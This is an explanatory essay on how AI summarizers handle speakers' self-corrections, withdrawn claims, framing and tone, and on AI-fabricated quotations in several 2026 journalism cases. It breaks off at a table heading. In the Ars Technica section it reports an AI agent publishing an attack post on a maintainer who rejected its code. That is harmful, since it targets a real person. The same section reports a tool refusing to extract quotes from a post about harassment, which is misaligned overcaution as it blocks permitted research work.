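Linguists call the words that a speaker replaces the *reparandum* and the words that replace them the *repair*. An editing phrase often comes between them. In Reyes's budget answer, the parts are:

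- **Words replaced:** "40 million"
- **Editing phrase:** "Sorry, scratch that"
- **Replacement:** "14 million"

A listener takes "40 million" out of the first sentence, puts "14 million" in its place and keeps the rest.

Speakers often omit the editing phrase. *Back to the Future* (2025), a study of recorded telephone conversations, examined 773 utterances in which speakers replaced some of their words. One speaker says "of the soviet military of the soviet government", and only the repeated "of the soviet" suggests that "government" replaces "military". A summarizer could easily mistake this for a list and report that the speaker meant both.

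It can also be unclear how much the speaker is taking back. If Reyes says, "We're 40 million over budget and three months late. Sorry, scratch that, two months," the new figure shows she is correcting only the delay. If she stops after "scratch that", she could be withdrawing only the delay or both claims, so a summarizer should flag the passage for the reporter.

Software can handle repairs well when the speaker makes them easy. In *VocalBench-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) used recordings in which a synthetic voice asks the wrong question, says something like "No, wait, I mean", and then asks the right one in full. A system that transcribed with Whisper and answered with GPT-4o kept 99% of its usual accuracy, while two of the smallest speech models kept less than 20%. But a system could pass this test by answering only the last question. Reyes's repair is harder because "14 million"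 makes no sense without the sentence before it.

The same combination of Whisper and GPT-4o did much worse with real voices in Lin, Chen and colleagues' *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026), which tests assistants that carry out spoken requests. In a typical correction, the speaker asks for a flight to New York and then changes it to Boston. The combination completed 18% of the tasks with such corrections, compared with 45% of all tasks. Corrections hardly affected the best system, GPT-Realtime, which completed 59% of those tasks and 60% of all tasks. Some assistants also began to act before the speaker had finished, which can't happen when a summarizer has the complete transcript.

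*Audio MultiChallenge* (Gosai, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) includes tests of how models handle speakers' corrections within a sentence and changes to earlier turns. Models passed 18% of these tests on average, and the best passed just under half. The people who recorded the conversations kept going until a model failed, so ordinary speech would probably cause fewer errors.

The evidence closest to summarization comes from medicine. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, checked 565 notes that three commercial AI products wrote from 142 medical consultations. In one consultation, a clinician proposes a thumb spica, a kind of splint, and immediately says, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One product's note reads "Thumb spica applied". The product treated a withdrawn plan as the final decision. The published lists of note-taking errors had no category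 for this, since the product neither invented the splint nor misread a "not" in the original proposal. Two of the products made this kind of error, but only in that one consultation, so the study shows that the error occurs but not how often.

### When the withdrawal comes much later

A summarizer that works through a long transcript in separate chunks can keep a claim and lose its withdrawal. Suppose Reyes says early in the interview that the line will probably open by June, and half an hour later says, "Forget what I said about June. I shouldn't have given a date." The error can then arise in three steps:

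1. A model summarizes the first chunk as "Reyes expects the line to open by June", which is accurate for that chunk.
2. A model summarizes a later chunk that contains the withdrawal but not the forecast. Without knowing what she said about June, it either omits the remark or writes that she declined to give a date.
3. A model combines the summaries. It has a specific forecast and at most a vague remark, so it keeps the forecast.

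*SPD-RAG* (2026) cites earlier researchers who named two problems with this method: one chunk may depend on another, and two chunks may conflict. Reyes's withdrawal causes both. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) adds that the final step can go wrong even if a model handled every chunk well. It also found that weaker models working on chunks often beat a stronger model reading everything at once. Chunking does little harm when a task needs little reasoning across chunks, which may be true of much of an interview. Overlapping the chunks would help only if the withdrawal came soon after the claim.

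Some tools instead keep a running summary and update it after each chunk. The model can then see the forecast when it reaches the withdrawal, but if it misses an update, the outdated statement can stay in the summary. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks an answer from a list in one pass, on logs of changing information. When the log came with a summary that omitted the last update, Jev chose the outdated answer in 61% to 100% of the questions that offered it, although the log contradicted it. The error was more common with longer logs. With a correct summary, Jev answered correctly in every condition. A model that writes summaries may make this error less often than one that only picks answers, but a tool that gives the model old notes should also give it the transcript.

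Even a model that has the whole conversation may not fully drop the earlier version. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous writing, planning and coding requests, along with clarifications. The models succeeded 43% and 46% of the time when the ambiguous request came first, compared with 50% and 55% when the clarification came first. Answers sometimes kept traces of the first interpretation even when the model had acknowledged the correction. Similarly, a model summarizing an interview could correctly report 14 million but call the overrun "huge" because it had first read 40 million.

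A tool that finds an outdated claim in a summary can rewrite the whole summary or edit only the affected words. *Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) compared these options using drafts written from the first half of a dialogue or news timeline. Editing scored highest for faithfulness on the dialogues, while rewriting scored highest on the timelines but changed more of the draft. These scores were automatic, and automatic scores can miss a withdrawn claim because it still appears in the source. For a finished interview, writing a new summary from the full transcript is simpler. Editing is more useful for live notes, or when Reyes emails a correction to a summary that an editor has already checked.

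### Withdrawing a reason but keeping the claim

Suppose Reyes says the line will probably open by June because the contractor has promised it and the trams have passed their tests. Later she says, "Actually, the contractor hasn't promised anything." She has withdrawn one of her reasons but not the forecast.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can make this distinction. Their experiment uses reasoning tasks, not interview summaries. In the simplest task, a model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority, so the model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw B's priority and ask again. In the *answer-preserving* condition, B also has the highest score and is still the right choice. In the *answer-changing* condition, someone else has the highest score.

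The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They also adapted three existing question sets: bAbI, which requires tracking a changing situation, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which require logical inference. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage. In the last two columns, the first number is for immediate answers and the second is for answers after a short written explanation.

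| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100 | 47 → 75 | 93 → 92 |
| bAbI | 76 | 65 → 80 | 56 → 80 |
| FOLIO | 63 | 31 → 54 | 81 → 81 |
| ProofWriter | 53 | 29 → 41 | 42 → 58 |

In the candidate task, every model started with the right answer, but more than half of the immediate answers were wrong when that answer should have stayed the same. The models often abandoned the conclusion along with the withdrawn reason. The exception was bAbI, where immediate answers were worse when the answer should have changed. Scores on the two logic tasks were low partly because the models were often wrong before the withdrawal.

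Explicit instructions helped only a little. Instructing five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised the accuracy of immediate answers by an average of 3.2 percentage points when the answer should stay the same and 1.9 points when it should change. An instruction to verify the previous answer raised accuracy by 0.8 points when the answer should stay the same and lowered it by 1.7 points when it should change. Training the models on examples from the same task helped far more, raising accuracy when the answer should stay the same by an average of 32 to 53 points, depending on the task. However, training on the candidate task added only 2 to 6 points on the other tasks.

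If summarizers make the same mistake, they will drop Reyes's June forecast when she has withdrawn only the contractor's promise. But the two tasks differ because rules determine the right candidate, whereas only Reyes can say whether she still expects the line to open by June. A summarizer should therefore report her forecast without judging whether it is still justified. It should leave out the promise or, if the promise was important, mention that she withdrew it.

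### What counts as a retraction

A formal definition comes from Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Honest but Wrong*. Suppose Reyes told the reporter 40 million because she had read an old spreadsheet, and she opens the new one after the interview. Under their definition, her original statement can then have one of three statuses:

- **Maintained:** She still believes the figure.
- **Retracted:** She no longer believes it, thinks the reporter would still find it credible, and tells the reporter it is false.
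- **Not retracted:** She no longer believes it and thinks the reporter would find it credible, but says nothing.

If she thinks the reporter would not find the figure credible, none of these applies, because there is no belief to correct.

Icard and colleagues describe a legal assistant who relies on an outdated rule and tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, when it is 15. The assistant was honest when speaking, so a rule against dishonest statements does not require a correction. They therefore add a duty of *persistent honesty*, which forbids a speaker to let someone go on believing what the speaker no longer believes. This duty requires a correction even if the assistant learns the current rule only after the deadline has passed. A moral theory that considers only consequences would not require one at that point, because the correction could no longer prevent any harm.

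The definition suits Reyes's emailed correction better than her slip. The framework counts a statement as dishonest if the speaker doesn't believe it when making it, so it would treat a slip of the tongue as a lie. It also requires the speaker to say that the earlier claim is false. "Forget what I said about June" better fits the weaker definition used by Park and colleagues, in which withdrawing a claim removes it without asserting the opposite.

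### A running record of claims

A summarizer could also keep track of which claims still stand as the conversation goes on. He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, built such a record for conversations with language models. One model classifies each utterance, for example as an observation or a revision, and ordinary software then updates the record. Suppose Reyes says, "We are 40 million over budget, so we'll have to drop two stops. Sorry, scratch that, 14 million." The system could handle this as follows:

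1. The model classifies the 40 million as an observation. The software enters it under Reyes's name and marks it as active.
2. The software enters the plan to drop two stops and notes that it depends on the 40 million.
3. The model classifies the correction as a revision. The software marks the 40 million as abandoned but keeps the entry, and adds 14 million as an active claim.
4. The software looks for claims that depend on the 40 million and finds the plan to drop two stops.
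5. A summarizer drafts its text, and the software checks each claim against the record. The 14 million passes. The 40 million fails, and so does the plan, because it depends on an abandoned claim.

Reyes may still intend to drop the stops, so a failed check should send the plan to an editor instead of deleting it. A claim passes the check only if everything it depends on still stands. If the record listed two reasons for the June forecast and Reyes withdrew one, the forecast would fail too, much as the models in the retraction experiment abandoned answers that were still right.

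The researchers tested the system on answering questions, not on summaries. In one test, a model received a stream of facts, 35% to 40% of which were later replaced. The smallest of five models answered 98% of simple questions correctly with the record and 46% with an ordinary search of the text. GPT-4o improved less, from 95% with the search to 98% with the record. The test supplied the updates in a structured form. When a model had to build the record from the raw text of long, open-ended conversations, the average score rose from 0.20 to 0.25 out of 1 for questions whose evidence had been revised, and did not improve for the rest.

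The record's accuracy depends on the model's classifications. On a 13-turn conversation, four models given the same detailed prompt had F1 scores from 0.59 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. Reyes's "Sorry, scratch that" should be fairly easy to classify, but the model might record a correction without such a phrase as a second claim and leave the first one active.

### Whether to leave out a corrected remark

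The record keeps the abandoned 40 million, so an editor can see that Reyes changed her figure. Some speakers and their lawyers would rather have no trace of such a remark. In the Star story about AI notetakers, Jeffrey Gifford, a corporate lawyer in San Antonio, describes removing the tools from virtual meetings before discussion begins. In a lawsuit or investigation, the other side may be able to demand the transcript, including remarks the speaker later corrected. Another lawyer, Doug Raymond, wants minutes to be accurate but also to have "the emphasis that the board would like". ABA Journal's *Use humans, not AI, to take meeting notes, attorneys say* reports that the New York City Bar Association urged lawyers in 2025 to consider whether it was wise to record and summarize a meeting at all.

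Speakers have a good case for leaving a slip of the tongue out of a summary. Reyes corrected herself within seconds, and "Reyes first said 40 million" would suggest that she had something to hide. An opponent could also quote the 40 million without the correction. But a reporter has no duty to give an interview the emphasis Reyes would like. When she changes her mind about the night buses, the change may be the most newsworthy part of the interview, and a summary that omits it protects her but deprives readers of that news.

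A slip could turn out to be news. If a leaked budget later shows an overrun of 40 million, the reporter will want to know whether Reyes misspoke or briefly gave the real figure. A summarizer can't tell which from the transcript and shouldn't hint at either. It can leave the slip out of the summary, and the reporter can keep the full transcript and check the figure.

Whether to include a view that a speaker abandoned also depends on the document's purpose. Board minutes mainly record the board's decisions, so a notetaker can often omit a view that a member dropped during the discussion. A news summary of the same discussion might need to include it.

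A remark omitted from the summary remains in the recording. In *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of AI tools for medical notes, Kuhn (2026) warns that companies and health systems may keep recordings, transcripts and drafts, which can become relevant in litigation. A speaker may therefore want the recording deleted too. But if someone later quotes Reyes as saying the line is 40 million over budget, the recording is her best proof that she corrected the figure immediately.

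## Shifts in the overall tone and position of a speaker

A summary can report each remark correctly and still misrepresent the speaker overall. Suppose Reyes says five things, in this order:

1. "All twelve trams passed their tests."
2. "The crew worked right through the winter, and I'm proud of them."
3. "We're 14 million over budget."
4. "We should have told the shops about the road closure sooner."
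5. "I'd still build this line again tomorrow."

Here are two summaries of those remarks:

> **Summary A:** Reyes admitted that shops should have heard about a road closure sooner and conceded that the line is 14 million over budget. She claimed that all twelve trams had passed their tests.

> **Summary B:** Reyes said that all twelve trams have passed their tests and that she would build the line again. She praised the crew for working through the winter and noted that the project is 14 million over budget.

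An editor who checked each claim in the two summaries against the transcript would find them all supported, but Summary A describes an official on the defensive and Summary B describes a confident one. The summaries differ in *framing*, the choice of what to emphasize and how to word it.

### Selection and order

Summary A omits Reyes's pride in the crew and her wish to build the line again, while Summary B omits her regret about the shops. Each summary also opens with the remarks that support its portrayal of her.

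Omissions can do more damage when an interview is about a person's life. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), a study of life-story interviews, describes a man who talked about doing well at school and then becoming addicted, which he connected to his family. A model's summary left out the early success and stated that his entire life had revolved around addiction, so a change that he had explained came across as a fixed trait.

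In a conversation with many speakers, selection can also remove someone's position altogether. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) examined summaries of European Parliament debates and found that every model tested under-represented people who spoke in the middle of a debate when it summarized the debate in one pass. Summarizing in stages, with a structure based on how political scientists analyse debates, reduced this problem. However, the models still represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when working from official translations.

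### Reporting verbs

"Admitted", "conceded" and "claimed" do much of the work in Summary A. Each adds something to "said":

| Verb | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| admitted, conceded | The claim is true, and Reyes was reluctant to say so. |
| claimed | The writer has doubts about it. |
| insisted | Somebody had challenged her. |
| noted, pointed out | The claim is true. |
| realized | The claim is true, and she had not always known it. |

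These verbs matter most in paraphrase. *Quotatives Indicate Decline in Objectivity in U.S. Political News* (2022) points out that paraphrase also gives the writer the most freedom to reword what the speaker said.

Journalists use attribution verbs in partisan ways. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (2020) looked at cases where a left- or right-leaning outlet attributed an opinion from its own side to a source on the other side. Both kinds of outlet favoured verbs such as "admit", "acknowledge" and "concede". They also used "understand", "realize" and "know", which can attribute a belief to someone who never stated it. Language models learn from news articles, among other texts, and may have picked up the same habits, but the paper didn't test that.

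"Said" is the safest choice for human readers, though it may not be neutral for a model that reads the summary later. In *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), putting "someone said that" before a claim more often reversed the direction in which models revised their probability estimates. This may be because people sometimes say "someone said" to hint that they don't believe the claim. The experiment used an anonymous "someone", so a named official might have a different effect.

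### Changes of tone in media interviews

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) is one of the few studies to use real interviews. Four models summarized 1,000 interviews from MediaSum, a collection of transcripts from the US broadcasters NPR and CNN, and 1,000 Amazon product reviews. An LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The researchers counted a change of framing if the two labels differed.

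One study tested whether summaries favoured one part of a transcript by splitting each transcript into thirds and using software to score how similar the summary was to each third. A summary counted as favouring the opening if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05.

| Model | Framing changed, interviews | Framing changed, reviews | Favoured the opening, interviews |
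|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 14.9% | 5.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 14.5% | 4.0% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 26.2% | 34.5% | 4.9% |

In interviews, nearly all changes in tone were to or from neutral. The models removed a negative tone somewhat more often than they added one. Between 8.9% and 13.1% of summaries turned a negative interview neutral, while between 7.3% and 8.6% turned a neutral one negative. Reversals between positive and negative made up less than 1%.

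The judge's mistakes could explain a good part of these changes. Alessa and colleagues checked it only on product reviews, where its label matched the customer's star rating 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of texts at random, about 15% of the pairs would contain at least one wrong label. The labels also describe the whole transcript, including the host's words, so they can't show whether a summary changed the guest's tone or just dropped a hostile question. Broadcasters often begin by introducing the topic, so even a good summary may resemble the opening.

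A prompt that described Llama 3 8B as an unbiased summarizer and included an instruction to preserve the original sentiment reduced framing changes in interviews only from 21.9% to 21.0%. The prompt also included an instruction not to omit the middle, but the share of summaries that favoured the opening rose from 4.0% to 19.7%.

All four models were small or old even in 2025. The published version of the study, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), covers more models and reports higher averages. In that version, 26.42% of outputs changed the sentiment and 10.12% favoured earlier material. The largest open model it added had 27 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how current leading models handle interviews.

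The published study also tested whether a change of tone affects readers. Seventy people read either product reviews or summaries of them, and said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after a summary and 52% after a review, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* The researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of tone, so a typical summary would probably have less effect.

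### Drift to the political centre

Tone and position can change separately, since a summary can keep a speaker's anger but soften her political position. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, looked for changes of political position in summaries of news articles. They had nine models summarize each of 1,000 articles labelled left, centre or right in about 100 tokens (words or word fragments). They instructed the models either to be faithful or to write from a centrist, left-wing or right-wing perspective. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary.

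When models were instructed to write from a centrist perspective, Gemini labelled about 90% or more of the summaries as centrist. The other perspectives were harder to produce. Gemini recognized Grok 4's left-wing summaries 95% of the time and its right-wing summaries 83% of the time, but the figures were 52% and 32% for DeepSeek V3.2, and 12% and 7% for the small open model Qwen 3 14B. When a summary missed the intended perspective, Gemini usually labelled it centrist and rarely placed it on the opposite side.

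For interviews, the faithful summaries matter most. When the five largest models wrote these summaries, Gemini's labels for them matched the original articles' labels only 41% to 44% of the time. This may overstate the loss of position, because the result depends on a single evaluator that tends to answer "centre". When Kennedy and colleagues had the models label 12,000 original articles, all the large commercial models, including Gemini, chose "centre" too often. Gemini scored 0.433 out of 1 on that task, on a slightly different measure, so it would have produced many mismatches even if every summary had kept the article's position. It also graded its own summaries along with those of its competitors.

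The researchers suggest that safety training makes models cautious and so more centrist, but they did not test this. A fairer measurement would have people compare each article with its summary and judge whether the position had moved. The direction of the shift is also open to dispute, since *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh) found that summaries of articles on five divisive US issues leaned towards Democratic perspectives.

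### Evidence from rewriting

When a model rewrites a text at its original length, lack of space can't explain a change of position. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 people write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini. Among those who relied on it heavily, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people who wrote alone. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied. The participants chose how much to use the model, so people with weak opinions may simply have relied on it more.

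A second test avoids that problem. The researchers had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked only to fix the grammar, reversed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted "perhaps", so the student sounded surer that America was not ready, even though the reason given no longer supported that conclusion.

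In these essays, the models tended to move the argument in favour of self-driving cars, so models do not always drift towards neutrality. The essays' wording also became less personal and more emotional. When told to make minimal edits, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, and in general revisions they added both positive and negative emotion words. The models usually had an expert's comments on the draft, which may have prompted some of the changes, but the emotional shifts were larger without them.

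Of the studies of rewriting, *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026) comes closest to interviews, because some of its 300 personal stories are transcripts of oral histories. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote each story under three instructions: to improve it, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Software measured 13 features of style. When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each feature in the same direction. Their versions had longer words, a more varied vocabulary, fewer contractions and fewer uses of "I". Contractions fell most in the oral histories.

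A third-person summary has to drop "I" and normally drops contractions, so those losses matter less here than changes in how strongly a speaker makes a point. In one oral history, an insurance executive tells listeners, "I wouldn't just shut yourself off to those opportunities." Gemini's rewrite has him say, "I urge you never to close yourself off to the unknown," which turns mild advice about career opportunities into a sweeping rule. The models also used words such as "because" less often and abstract nouns more often, which can remove a speaker's reasons while keeping the conclusion.

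The instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by 32%. It worked better on what the models added than on what they removed. The increase in emotion words shrank by about 55%, but the loss of first-person pronouns shrank by only 10% to 15%, and words expressing causes still became rarer. Sometimes the instruction backfired. When one narrator wrote about messaging a stranger to ask if they were okay, Claude added, "Something inside me shifted." In an interview summary, that would attribute an invented feeling to a real person.

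The two studies seem to disagree about how much models change meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that models change it substantially, while van Nuenen concludes that the changes are mostly in style. Both relied partly on the same kind of software, which converts texts into numbers and compares them. This method mixes style with meaning and can give a high similarity score to two sentences that differ only by a "never". The individual examples are therefore more reliable than the scores as evidence that models can change what a person is arguing, though they don't show how often this happens.

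### The case for neutral prose

A neutral summary spares readers noise. If Reyes says, "Some idiot parked across the tracks, so the test started an hour late," the summary needs to include the delay but not the insult. Heated prose may also put readers off. In *When AI Rewrites the News*, an experiment with about 180 US participants, models rewrote news articles in a neutral or extreme tone, and readers responded to the extreme versions with more negative emotions and less trust. Even calm, accurate text can influence people. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, describes research in which accurate AI summaries of history shifted readers' opinions, which is a reason for a summarizer to keep its own views out.

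These arguments concern the writer's tone, but an interview summary also has to convey the speaker's. Suppose Reyes says of the contractor, "They had people working in the freezing cold with no heating. It's a disgrace, and I'll resign before I sign with them again." A neutral model might write, "Reyes expressed concerns about working conditions and the future of the contract." Every word is defensible, but the summary omits her anger and her threat to resign, so readers would think she was open to another contract. Neutral wording can also remove irony.

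Neutral-sounding prose may still frame what a speaker said. "Expressed concerns", for example, presents an accusation as a worry. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compared news summaries from 27 models with human-written ones and found that the models' summaries often contained more framing.

*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) presents a method that preserves morally charged words from news articles better than existing approaches, without lowering the overall quality of the summaries. When summarizing an interview, the writer can keep the narration plain and attribute the strong words to the speaker: "Reyes called the lack of heating a disgrace and said she would resign before signing with the contractor again." The summary can still omit "idiot", because her answer was about a late test, not the driver. If she had been asked about the contractor's director and called him an idiot,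 the insult would be her answer, and the summary should at least report that she thinks he is incompetent.

A summary can also overstate a speaker's anger. If Reyes spent 50 minutes calmly explaining the project and one minute on the heating, a three-sentence summary that gives one sentence to her remark about the disgrace makes her seem far angrier than she was. The remark may still deserve that space because it is news. The writer can then say that she was answering a question about the contractor, and use the other two sentences for the project.

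## How paraphrases end up inside quotation marks

A paraphrase that changes a speaker's tone does more damage inside quotation marks, because readers take the wording as the speaker's own. In 2026, writers had to withdraw or correct AI-made quotations at a technology news site, in a senior editor's newsletter, in the New York Times and in a book about truth. Three of the writers were quoting published texts or public remarks, and the fourth blames AI editing of his manuscript. None of them was condensing an interview, but a reporter who asks a chatbot for the best quotes from a transcript runs a similar risk.

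### Three ways to misquote someone

Such quotations arise in different ways, but news coverage tends to call them all "hallucinated" or "fabricated". The Reyes interview can illustrate three kinds.

| Error | What the article prints | What the transcript contains |
|---|---|---|
| A summary rendered as a quotation | "We expect to open by June," Reyes said. | "The line will probably open by June." |
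| Invented words | "A tram is a promise on rails," Reyes said. | Nothing like it |
| Real words credited to the wrong source | Reyes called the line "a vanity project". | "My predecessor called it a vanity project." |

An editor can fix the June sentence by removing the quotation marks and restoring "probably", but has to delete the line about promises on rails. The "vanity project" quotation needs to be attributed to a different speaker. A verbatim check would catch only the first two errors.

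### Ars Technica and Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account he identified as an AI agent, and the account published a blog post attacking him by name. He described the episode on his own blog, and the technology site Ars Technica covered it on February 13.

An Ars Technica article quoted Shambaugh as writing that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that this sentence does not appear in his blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says Ars Technica never contacted him. He guesses that the reporters asked a chatbot for quotes from his site, which blocks AI tools, and that the chatbot made some up when it couldn't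 open the page.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, gave a different explanation in a statement that appears in full in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*:

1. He asked an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract exact passages from Shambaugh's post for his outline.
2. The tool refused because the post described harassment, which its content policy restricted.
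3. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. During that exchange he ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words instead of the words themselves.
5. He was ill with a fever and rushing to finish, and he didn't compare the quotes in his outline with the blog.

Shambaugh guessed that the chatbot invented words for a page it had never read, while Edwards's account is that it had the text and reworded it. Edwards knows what he did, but he also had a reason to prefer the milder explanation. Another of the misquotations gives his account a little support. It quoted Shambaugh as warning that false content about a person "can become part of a persistent public record", and Shambaugh had actually wondered what another AI agent searching the internet would make of the attack on him.

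Ars Technica took the article down after an hour and 42 minutes, going by the times in MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026). Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologized to Shambaugh and wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Edwards said his co-author had no part in the error. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that the site then dismissed Edwards.

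Ars Technica had a rule against publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and used for demonstration. Edwards said that he and his colleague wrote the article themselves, and that he had meant to use AI only for his notes. The generated sentences entered the article through those notes. A rule that covers only who drafts the article can fail to prevent this.

### Peter Vandermeersch's newsletter

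Peter Vandermeersch is a former editor of the Dutch newspaper NRC and a former chief executive of the Irish branch of Mediahuis, which owns NRC. In late 2025 he became Mediahuis's fellow for journalism and society and started a newsletter, in which he often wrote about maintaining journalistic standards in the age of AI. Some posts also ran as articles in Mediahuis newspapers.

In March 2026, NRC reported that 15 of 53 pieces contained false quotations, dozens in all. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) describes two checks behind that finding. NRC could not find the quotations in the articles and studies Vandermeersch had cited. Seven of the people he had quoted then confirmed that they had never made the statements. The second check was necessary because a quotation missing from the cited source may still be a genuine one from another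 source.

In *I am admitting my mistake*, Vandermeersch admitted the errors. He had summarized reports with ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's Notebook tool and worked from the summaries without checking them. His statement contains three different explanations. He wrote that he should have presented the words as paraphrases, which suggests that he turned the summaries into quotations himself. He also wrote that some quotations reflected his interpretation of what people had said. And he blamed language models for producing "irresistible quotes", which suggests that the software supplied finished quotations.

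The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) argues that it matters whether AI tools invented the quotations or Vandermeersch put quotation marks around a summary. In the first case, his fault was failing to verify them. In the second, he broke a further rule, because he knew he was not looking at anyone's exact words. He declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

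Emily Bell, a journalism professor at Columbia University and one of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, rejects the idea that he was paraphrasing. He had quoted her as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". She told NRC that she hoped she had never said it, because it made her sound like an idiot. In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), she argues that the words can't be a paraphrase because there was no original. Vandermeersch had credited quotations from eight people to a special issue on the future of journalism. According to Bell, none of the eight appeared in it, although she co-hosts a related podcast. She searched for anything similar she might have said elsewhere and found nothing.

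Bell's evidence is good for those eight quotations, which look invented, but Vandermeersch may still be right that others began as paraphrases of real reports. The origin of many may never be known. Dozens of the quotations still could not be verified nine months later, according to *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*, a Polish feature on the affair (Koterba, 2026).

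Mediahuis temporarily suspended Vandermeersch. Its chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, said Vandermeersch had not followed the company's rules on diligence, human oversight and transparency, according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. Two Mediahuis newspapers, the Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph, took his articles down. Vandermeersch also admitted he had known for months that some quotations were wrong and had not corrected them, a failure that can't be attributed to an AI tool.

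### The New York Times and Pierre Poilievre

The clearest example of a summary presented as a quotation comes from the New York Times. On April 14, 2026, its Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the article attributed the remark to a March speech and ran both in print and online. On May 1, the newspaper replaced the remark with quotations from an April speech.

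The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced part of the editors' note. The editors wrote that the remark attributed to Poilievre was an "A.I.-generated summary of his views" on Canadian politics, which the AI had presented as a quotation. They said the reporter should have checked the output of the tool, which they did not name. They also said Poilievre did not call anyone a turncoat in the April speech, which leaves open whether he has used the word on another occasion.

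By this account, the software added the quotation marks, so the reporter may have had no sign that she was reading a summary. The change matters because calling politicians "turncoats" accuses them of betrayal. If the article had said only that Poilievre criticized politicians who switched parties, readers would have learned his position without being told he had insulted anyone.

The error stayed online for 17 days. A reader named Iris appears to have questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication, according to Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, which first ran in the Canadian magazine The Walrus. The newspaper later emailed its freelancers about its AI policy. In *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*, Pugliese reads the email as a response to the case, although the newspaper described it as a periodic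 reminder and the reporter whose article contained the error was on staff.

### *The Future of Truth*

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI changes people's sense of reality, came out in May 2026. Within a week, New York Times reporter Ben Mullin asked Rosenbaum for the source of a quotation from an unnamed researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. On May 19, the Times reported on its front page that the book contained quotes made up by AI.

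In October, Rosenbaum (2026) put the number of quotations that did not hold up at 26 (*I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*). *The Future of Truth* has more than 400 citations, but a citation may not involve a quotation, so dividing 26 by the number of citations would not give an error rate.

Rosenbaum disclosed in the acknowledgments that he had used AI to organize research, summarize documents and refine his language. He writes that AI "fixed" some quotations over 15 months of editing. A quotation could therefore have been accurate when he added it to the manuscript and been altered later, and checking it against its source before the AI edited the text would not have caught the change. Similarly, Claude Haiku reversed one of the writer's claims in the student essay when asked only to correct the grammar.

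His explanation may not cover all 26. He accepts that the technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the words he attributed to her. An AI edit may have changed a real remark beyond recognition, or a tool may have invented the quotation. For the new edition, he found an accurate quotation and confirmed it with her by text message.

The manuscript went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum recalls that he and his editors caught the clumsy errors, such as dead links and quotes without a source, but missed some that read smoothly. Editors mostly question what looks wrong, so they are less likely to question a fluent quotation that fits the argument. The unnamed researcher was a particular problem because nobody could ask that person to confirm the words.

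### Where the errors arose

The table compares the four cases, relying on the writers' and editors' own explanations where nothing better is available.

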